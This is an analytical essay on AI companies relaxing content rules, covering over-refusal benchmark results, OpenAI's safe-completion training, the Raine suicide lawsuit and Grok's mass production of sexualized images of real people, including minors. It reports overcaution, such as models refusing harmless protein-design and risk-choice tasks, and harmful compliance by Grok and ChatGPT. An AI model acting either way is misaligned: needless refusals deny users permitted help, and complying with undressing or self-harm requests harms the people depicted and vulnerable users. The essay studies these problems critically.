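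OpenAI's desire for more users explains the same launch at least as well as competition does. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) cites a claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour after the new image tool came out. Many people were using the tool to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's earlier models had refused to imitate studios, so the tool's most popular use depended partly on a relaxed rule. The tool was also much better at drawing, so we can't tell from the figure how many people came because of the rule change.

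xAI doesn't fit the copying story well. Grok was far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings, and ChatGPT had the stricter rules, so xAI was loosening to catch up with a stricter competitor. In the game, it is the firm that moves first.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that OpenAI had seen strong user demand for adult content. She said its plan to allow such content might be an attempt to keep its market share while drawing people away from niche services such as Replika. Two months before announcing the plan, Altman said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2025) that he was proud OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar", one of several things that would "juice growth", but admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted". He didn't mention a rival. The record contains more direct evidence that companies wanted growth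 than that they copied one another's rules.

### Objections and replies

Defenders answer that users asked for these changes, and that competition is supposed to give customers what they want. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of AI chat users conducted in late 2025, gives this some support. Of 170 answers to a question about what frustrated users most, 22.4% mentioned invented facts and 15.3% mentioned censorship or needless refusals, the second most common complaint. Among Grok's users, content policy was the top reason for choosing it.

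Critics can accept all of this and still object, because a survey of users doesn't measure harm to anyone else. Users may also prefer something that is bad for them, as the test users did when they liked the flattering model. Demand is a good reason to relax a rule when the person who wants the content also bears the risk, as with an adult reading an erotic story, but a poor one when someone else bears it.

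Some of the same survey's results also count against the critics' argument. More than 80% of respondents used at least two chatbots, which fits the claim that a strict company can easily lose business. Yet complaints about censorship were mostly about ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which had the highest average satisfaction, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for Grok. Someone who uses several chatbots can take a refused request elsewhere and return for everything else, so strictness may hurt a company much less than the drop from 50 to 35 in the game. The survey is weak evidence either way, because it recruited mainly from online technology communities and had only 26 ratings of Grok.

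Another objection is that OpenAI had signalled some of the changes by May 2024, when it said in the first Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. Grok-2's permissive images came three months later and xAI's sexualized companions more than a year later, so OpenAI can't have taken the idea from either.

This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI merely copied xAI, but a weaker one to the wider argument about competition. Companion apps had shown years earlier that people would pay for erotic chat, and OpenAI knew this from Replika. A company can also hold a plan for a long time and carry it out only when growth slows. The early signal shows that the idea was sincere, or at least old, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI announced it in October 2025.

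Competition might even raise standards. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) takes an argument first made about social media, that companies competing for users have stronger reasons to moderate content well, and applies it to AI. The rapid withdrawal of HH fits this argument, since users noticed the flattery and disliked it. The argument works for faults that customers can see and care about. But competition does much less to protect people who aren't customers, and it is slow to protect a user who enjoys a conversation that is making him ill.

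### What each view predicts

Statements of motive will rarely settle which account is right, because a company can want growth and also be right that a rule was foolish. But the two accounts predict differences in which rules change, when, and with what preparation.

| | If competition drove the changes | If they corrected over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a rival makes a similar change | Whenever the company finds that a rule blocks harmless requests |
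| Subject | Areas that draw the most users | Areas where harmless refusals are common and likely harm is low |
| Measurement | Plenty on usage, little on harm | Needless refusals and harm, before and after the change |
| Other limits | Weaken wherever they cost users | Hold or tighten |

Timing is the weakest of these tests. AI companies release products so often that almost any change will follow a rival's within a few months, so a short gap means little unless the company also held back while its rivals did. The subject of a change is better evidence, but only at the extremes. A company that stops refusing to translate a question about cannabis is probably correcting a mistake, since few people will choose a chatbot for that reason. Sexual pictures of real people attract many users and do serious harm, so a company can hardly claim that permitting them corrects a mistake. Caricatures of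 politicians are popular and mostly harmless, so allowing them fits both accounts.

A company's measurements are better evidence of whether it loosened a rule to correct over-refusal or to grow. To tell whether it has corrected over-refusal, it needs to know how many harmless requests it refuses and how much harm the looser rule lets through, whereas usage figures are enough if its aim is growth.

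## How often models refuse harmless requests, and what fewer refusals cost

Researchers outside the companies have counted needless refusals since 2023. They found that over-refusal was a real problem in early chatbots, but that on standard tests most of it had disappeared from OpenAI's models by the time the company rewrote its Model Spec in February 2025. This makes it harder to call the rewrite a correction.

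### How researchers measure over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that look dangerous. It also needs dangerous prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by only a few words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its unsafe partner asks how to kill a person. Other safe prompts ask about crimes in video games, events such as the invasion of Kuwait, or the private details of fictional characters.

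Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly requests like one for James Bond's social security number. It answered only one of the unsafe prompts. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

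Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to words such as "kill" and paying too little attention to what the sentence meant. Much of Llama 2's caution also came from its system prompt, a standing instruction that Meta recommended placing before every conversation. Without that prompt, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Meta dropped the recommendation after this and other criticism, which made the model more willing to answer, with no retraining.

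XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of prompts to build a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and turn each one into five harmless prompts that a chatbot might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether the results were harmless. The final test had 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

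The test covered 32 models. For each company, the table gives the share of the hard, harmless prompts that an earlier and a later model refused.

| Company | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
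| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

Three of the four companies moved sharply towards answering, while Google moved just as sharply towards refusing. The size of these changes is less reliable than their direction. The hard prompts were chosen because leading models of the time refused them, so a later model would tend to refuse fewer of them even if it were no more willing to answer in general.

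Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. In an illustration by Cui and colleagues, 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic. At that rate, the full set would contain more than 1,400 harmful prompts, more than the hard subset has in total. Harmful prompts are also the most likely to end up in the hard subset, because it consists of prompts that models refused. The ideal score on that subset is therefore probably somewhat above zero.

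Across the 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. The January 2024 version refused far fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor, but only 62% of the toxic ones. GPT-4 was much safer and refused about as few harmless prompts as the January 2024 GPT-3.5.

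GPT-4o's results weaken the case for defending the 2025 changes as a correction. The original version, released in May 2024, refused 6.7% of the hard prompts, and the August 2024 version refused 13.0%. These rates were among the lowest in the study, and OpenAI released both versions before it rewrote the Spec around intellectual freedom. This suggests that OpenAI had corrected most of its over-refusal of ordinary text requests under its older, stricter rules.

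However, the test doesn't cover many of the areas where OpenAI later relaxed its rules. It has no image requests, so it doesn't measure how often the image tool refused harmless edits. It also has few of the political requests that concerned OpenAI when it wrote about shutting viewpoints out of public life.

### Refusals in 2026

The most useful recent comparison is a by-product of a persuasion study, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six models, and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed on it. Jordan also recorded when a company's filter stopped a request before the model finished answering. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a substantial number of these blocks, so the table gives them for that model alone.

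| Test | Opus 5, refused by the model | Opus 5, blocked by the filter | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset (harmless) | 6.2% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 59.7% | 34.6% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

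Models have almost stopped making the crude mistakes of 2023, such as treating a can of coke as a drug. They still refuse many harmless prompts that are designed to provoke refusals, such as those in FalseReject, a newer test.

Filters now cause much of Anthropic's remaining over-refusal. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the filter blocked about three quarters of the requests that Opus 5 did not answer. Counting only the refusals the model wrote itself would make Opus 5 seem unusually willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. The model and filter together turned away 23.6% of the hard harmless prompts and 94.3% of the harmful ones. A company in this position can reduce over-refusal by adjusting its filter, without changing the model or the written rules.

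Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers detect a refusal. They often just search for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan found that this shortcut gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model declines in a conversational tone. Small differences between published refusal rates therefore mean little unless the researchers counted refusals in the same way.

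General tests also hide large differences between subjects. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set differ only in their target: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or a germ under special government control. They gave each task to 19 models five times in May 2026.

Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the tasks on ordinary human proteins. Opus 4.6 refused about as many, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three versions refused every one of the most dangerous tasks, so Opus 4.7 blocked no more of those than the earlier versions did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the ordinary tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8% and xAI's Grok 4.20 3.0%.

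Grok's result is the surprising one, because its maker is the company best known for permissiveness. Grok refused all 15 additional prompts that openly asked for help with causing harm, as did GPT-5.5 and all the Claude models. In this narrow field, it separated harmless from harmful requests better than the models of stricter companies did.

Weidener and colleagues work for a company that uses AI for science, and their scoring deserves some caution. They count refusals in the most dangerous group of tasks as successes, even though those tasks also have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, and a scientist might design such a protein as a first step toward a treatment. Their finding about the ordinary human proteins doesn't depend on how they score these refusals.

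Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5, then its top model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but it still barred risky work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It was more cautious about cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's cybersecurity filters will still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

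New models can also refuse in ways nobody seems to have intended. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models hypothetical choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, although the order has nothing to do with harm. The filter's decisions came with no explanation.

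Models that process speech do even worse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded harmful. The refusal rate fell across the tested models when they also received a written description of the background sounds, so part of the problem is that they make poor use of those sounds.

### Political and controversial speech

SpeechMap, a public project that a pseudonymous developer launched in April 2025, tests whether models will argue for unpopular opinions. None of the tests above covers this, although OpenAI's language about intellectual freedom mostly concerned it. SpeechMap prompts models to write arguments on disputed political subjects, including criticism of governments, and another model classifies each response as compliance, evasion or refusal.

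TechCrunch reported at the launch that OpenAI's models had become more likely to refuse political requests over time. GPT-4.1, which came out two months after the new Model Spec, refused slightly less often than its immediate predecessors but more often than one of OpenAI's 2024 models. xAI's Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of the requests, compared with an average of 71.3% across all models.

These results support the correction view better than OR-Bench does. OpenAI's models were refusing few harmless questions about crime or medicine, but they had become more likely to refuse those about politics, the subject on which OpenAI made its strongest promises in the February 2025 text. The small change in GPT-4.1 also fits OpenAI's warning that its models lag behind its rules.

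SpeechMap counts every refusal as a failure to comply, whether or not it was justified. A model scores as badly for refusing to write propaganda against a minority as for refusing to criticize a tax, so a score near 100% is not obviously the right target. In 2024, The Future of Free Speech partly avoided this problem by comparing requests on opposite sides of the same dispute.

The figures show companies changing at different times and sometimes in opposite directions. Refusals by Meta's models fell on both kinds of test, counting the drop Meta advertised for Llama 4. OpenAI's models became much more willing to answer ordinary requests, but on politics they became less willing before beginning to reverse. Google's models became much stricter in early 2024 but were considerably less strict by 2026. Anthropic relaxed between Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, tightened on biology in 2026 and relaxed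 again within months. xAI was already permissive on politics in early 2025, so it had little left to loosen there.

### How safe-completion training works

Most of these shifts don't show whether a company got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or accepted more risk. OpenAI's safe-completion training, first used in GPT-5 in August 2025, is the best-documented attempt to get better at telling them apart.

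*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the older method, which taught a model to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, for the technical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model gave a full answer with figures when the request was in dry engineering language, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. A malicious user could therefore get help by sounding professional, and an innocent user could be refused because of blunt wording.

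The new method judges the answer instead, and OpenAI teaches it in two stages.

In the first, OpenAI shows a model a prompt together with the written policy for that subject. The model reasons about the policy and chooses among a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that offers alternatives. A second model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

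In the second stage, the model practises on many prompts and receives a reward for each answer. One grader scores how safe the answer is, *s*, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores how helpful it is, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

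*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, four possible answers to the firework question might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions with figures | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and an offer to help plan a licensed display | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with some borderline technical detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

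Full instructions earn no reward, however useful they are, and a curt refusal earns little, so the model learns to offer safe help instead. GPT-5 answered the real question much like the third row. It withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and offered a blank circuit template for the user to fill in from the manufacturer's data.

The fourth row shows a possible weakness. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a mild violation can raise the combined score if it makes the answer helpful enough. OpenAI says it aims for strict compliance with its policy, but whether the formula achieves that depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

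### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a smaller model, meant to differ only in their style of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on ordinary prompts and much more helpful on malicious ones, gaining more than a point on a four-point scale. The researchers scored helpfulness only for answers they had already judged safe, so the gain on malicious prompts came from replacing bare refusals with warnings and legal alternatives.

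The version became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit the weakness in the reward formula. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Outside reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. In the controlled experiment, they judged 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the older-style answers safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older-style answer more helpful in 30%, and called the rest ties.

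OpenAI also loosened its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The earlier policy required the model to refuse anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one bases the decision on whether an answer would give meaningful practical help. For example, the model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques. Some of the extra helpfulness may therefore come from the looser policy rather than the training.

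The human reviewers rated the new style at least as safe as the old one, which partly answers this doubt. They never saw OpenAI's policy and used their own idea of what was dangerous, so the company could not have improved their ratings by redefining harm.

Other work supports the idea that a model can become more useful without changing what it must withhold. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model's refusals more constructive while it still refuses the same requests. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that models had refused on some attempts and answered on others, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. A model that refuses a request can therefore often say something harmless about the same subject, and training can teach it to do so unprompted.

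A company can therefore cut many wrongful refusals without changing its rules, by training its models and filters better, as in the earlier trade-off example. Over-refusal tests count only refusals of requests that their designers consider harmless, so high scores can't justify a change such as allowing erotica, which the Spec told the model to refuse.

### The Raine family's claim

Test scores also show little about what happens to people after a model answers. The most serious allegation that OpenAI's rule changes led to a death comes from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August.

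In an amended complaint in October 2025, they argued that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its protections twice before Adam's death. They say its 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but the May 2024 Model Spec required it to keep the conversation going. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and merely asked the model to take care. They also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share of chats mentioning self-harm rose from 1.6% to 17%.

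The two versions of the Spec differ less than this account suggests. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give people room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It also told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. The February 2025 version kept each of these points in substance.

In February, OpenAI moved its rule on self-harm without making instructions acceptable. It created its classes of prohibited, restricted and sensitive content and put self-harm outside them, in a section on risky situations. In the introduction to that version, OpenAI named self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model could do by simply obeying a user, and said that such requests "require refusal or extra caution".

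The family's argument about May 2024 is stronger. Refusing is simple, but a model that must keep talking and never help has to judge every reply, perhaps for hours, and the two duties can conflict when a distressed user asks something that sounds innocent. OpenAI had a reason for the change, since cutting off someone in crisis may leave them more alone. But the change made safety depend much more on the model's judgment, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

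OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. A jury had not yet heard evidence from either side.

Many more cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The number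 of suits is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't show whether the wording of the Model Spec contributed to it.

### What the case can show about cause

The Spec could have contributed to Adam's death only if OpenAI trained the model he used on the changed text and that training altered the model's answers in a way that affected what he did.

The publication dates don't settle any of this, because OpenAI's models can lag behind its rules. The model Adam was using in February 2025 may have behaved as it had in January. The conduct his parents describe, which includes discussing methods of suicide, would also have broken both versions of the rules. If their account is right, the model failed to follow its instructions, and the cause may have been its training or missing filters more than OpenAI's written rules.

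The company's training records could help answer this question by showing when it began training the model on each rule. Experts could also replay the conversations on versions trained before and after a change and compare the answers, although Adam would have written different messages if the model had answered him differently.

The increase in his use is harder to interpret. The chatbot may have encouraged him to keep talking, a worsening illness may have led him to use it more often, or both may have happened.

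A verdict might not settle the point about the Spec either. Under California law, the family has to show that the product was a substantial factor in the death, not that it was the only cause. A jury could find for them because OpenAI failed to warn parents or to stop a conversation it had flagged, without deciding whether the rewritten rules mattered. It could also find for OpenAI on the ground that nobody can prove what caused this death, even if the rules had made the model more dangerous in general.

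The case does expose a gap in the tests of over-refusal. Cui and colleagues list a question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries among the harmless prompts that models wrongly reject. The question is harmless when a nursing student asks it, but may not be when a teenager asks it after spending the evening describing his despair. XSTest and OR-Bench send each prompt on its own, without the earlier messages that the safest reply depends on, so a company could improve its score on both while its model became worse at handling the teenager's conversation. OpenAI's evidence for safe completions doesn't fill the gap, because Yuan and colleagues reported results for illegal activity, erotica, hate and private information, but not for self-harm.

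## Grok's permissive modes and the sexualized images of 2025–26

xAI sold looser limits more openly than any other large AI company. OpenAI presented its changes as corrections to particular rules, whereas xAI gave Grok modes with names such as "Spicy" and "Unhinged" and made permissiveness part of the product. In December 2025 it also put an image editor inside X, where anyone with an account could use it on other people's photographs. Researchers estimate that users made roughly two to three million sexualized images in less than two weeks.

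### What the modes allowed and what xAI still banned

In August 2025, xAI added Spicy mode, which let people generate adult pictures, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Musk later described a narrower standard, saying that in the United States Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film might. xAI also says in its terms of service that the system may generate "sexual situations", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

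Most of the case for spicy mode depends on the people depicted being imaginary. An adult who asks for a nude picture of someone who doesn't exist puts nobody else at risk, so people who favour looser rules can reasonably defend allowing it, but that argument doesn't extend to digitally undressing a real person.

xAI's companion characters are harder to present as a correction of anything. Ani, the best known, is an anime-style woman in a short black dress who chats with the user. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained her instructions, which told the model to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and to be always a little aroused. The instructions for another character told it to throw in a question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. A company doesn't need a jealous girlfriend to stop its chatbot refusing harmless requests, but such a character may well keep people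 talking, and Musk was by then measuring Grok's success in seconds of use.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that the website didn't check ages, while the app asked new users their age and accepted their answers without verifying them.

xAI's usage policy was stricter than its product. The version in force from January 2025 (xAI (2025)) told users not to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualize children or violate anyone's privacy. When Grok began posting pictures of minors in minimal clothing, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) pointed out that they appeared to break this policy.

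The policy was less clear about adults. An edited photograph that shows a woman in a bikini without her consent is humiliating but not plainly pornographic, and most of the pictures that followed were of this kind. But by August 2026 the company, now called SpaceXSI, had a policy that forbade "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other edit that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context (SpaceXSI (2026)).

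xAI therefore never gave users contractual permission to undress people. Its limits were loose in the model and the filters.

### How people used the editor

A user on X could reply to a photograph of a woman, tag Grok's account and type something like "put her in a bikini". Grok would then post the edited picture as a public reply, where the woman's own followers could see it. This could happen without her consent and even if she didn't use Grok. An ordinary chatbot would have sent the picture privately to the user, who would then have had to decide whether to publish it.

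*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, so the figures describe how people used Grok's account in general.

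In some of the worst cases, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as showing them as ballerinas. Men then replied to the posts with sexual requests, and Grok carried them out.

On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Musk's posts probably contributed a good deal to the increase, although the editing feature was only days old and might have spread without him.

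### How many images there were

Four counts circulated widely, and journalists often quoted them without saying how they differed. They came from Conger and colleagues for the New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate; Bouchaud's study; and the researcher Genevieve Oh. Salvaggio (2026) and many others repeated Oh's figure of about 6,700 undressing images an hour.

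| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they found | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% sexualized; 101 images appeared to show sexualized children | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women | 1.8 million images |
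| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger | None |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images from Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour | None, unless someone applies the rate to other days |

According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH scaled up its sample to match the roughly 4.6 million images it estimated Grok had made in the period. Each of the 101 images of children in the sample therefore represents about 231 in the estimated total of 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved that estimate to anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging people's ages would add to that uncertainty.

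Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That figure is the middle of the CCDH's estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH hadn't established that every sexualized picture of a child met the legal definition of such material.

The CCDH also defined "sexualized" broadly, to include anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions or covered in a suggestive fluid. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group said it hadn't examined the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't tell who had consented. Some of the three million images must show adults who asked for a silly picture of themselves, and others may show invented people. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how much sexualized imagery Grok made, but it doesn't show how many people were victims.

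Bouchaud's 2%, which people have also misread, covers everyone in the sample who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Bouchaud then checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of the CCDH's sample. Applied to the CCDH's total, the lower rate would still give about 7,000 images, instead of 23,000. This is only a rough check, because Bouchaud warned against generalizing from the sample, most of which dates from before the surge.

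The other figures agree fairly well. Averaged over their periods, the CCDH's estimate comes to about 11,400 sexualized images an hour and the Times's to about 8,300, compared with Oh's 6,700. The Times counted only women, which partly explains why its figure is lower than the CCDH's. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and a court dismissed the case. Readers who distrust the group can use the Times's figure and reach much the same view of the scale.

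For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, took years to collect the 43,000 videos it hosted at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than an edited photograph and is usually more explicit, so the two totals don't measure equal amounts of harm.

### What xAI and X knew beforehand

Siddiqui and colleagues spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously. Neither company answered their detailed questions. The former employees said the policy began to change well before the image editor became available on X.

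xAI had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to make it. In the spring of 2025 it asked the staff who help train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing content, including sexual content. By the summer it was allowing staff to label AI-made nudes. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The public knew too. In June, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

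X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X mainly found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, a method that doesn't detect newly edited photographs. Staff also had trouble working out whom to tell at xAI.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is not direct evidence of how many people worked on image filters, but it does suggest how much xAI was spending on safety overall. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. xAI merged its editing tools into X the same month.

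The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as one of the largest online platforms, to assess such risks and take steps to reduce them. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports under this law and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

Together, these facts are strong evidence that both companies neglected a danger their own staff had pointed out, but weaker evidence that anyone decided to let users undress real people in images. xAI did decide to train Grok on sexual material, and it released the editor without filters that could catch an instruction as plain as "remove her clothes". A company correcting over-refusal would have wanted to know which harmful requests the looser model let through, and xAI had staff who could have identified them.

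### Musk's replies and the French prosecutors' suspicion

xAI at first answered reporters with the phrase "legacy media lies", as Salvaggio recounts. X then said that it would punish people who made illegal pictures with Grok just as it punishes those who post such pictures themselves. Grok's account posted its own apology, about "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted. But a chatbot writes such a post in answer to a user's prompt, so it is poor evidence of what the company believed.

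Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts gets an unexpected result, xAI fixes the bug at once. His first statement doesn't contradict the counts by the CCDH and Bouchaud, because he spoke only of naked images and the children they counted were mostly wearing bikinis or other revealing clothes. His point about hacking fits the evidence badly, because AI Forensics found that users had asked for the images in ordinary words.

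In March 2026, French prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone may have deliberately stirred up the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. They noted that the merged company, formed when SpaceX bought xAI, planned to list its shares that June. According to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*, Le Monde reported that the prosecutors read several of Musk's posts as encouragement to make non-consensual images.

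Musk had earlier called the French investigation a "political attack". The US Justice Department refused to help and accused France of using a criminal case to regulate an American business, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026).

The prosecutors have said they suspect a plan but have published no proof of one. Musk's posts and the growth in traffic fit a simpler explanation equally well, that he found the pictures funny and enjoyed the attention.

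### The restrictions of January 2026

On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to digitally undress people. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. Critics said X was charging for the abuse instead of stopping it.

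Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. Two days later, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and X announced broader limits. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok would also stop users from generating such pictures by other means in places where they are illegal.

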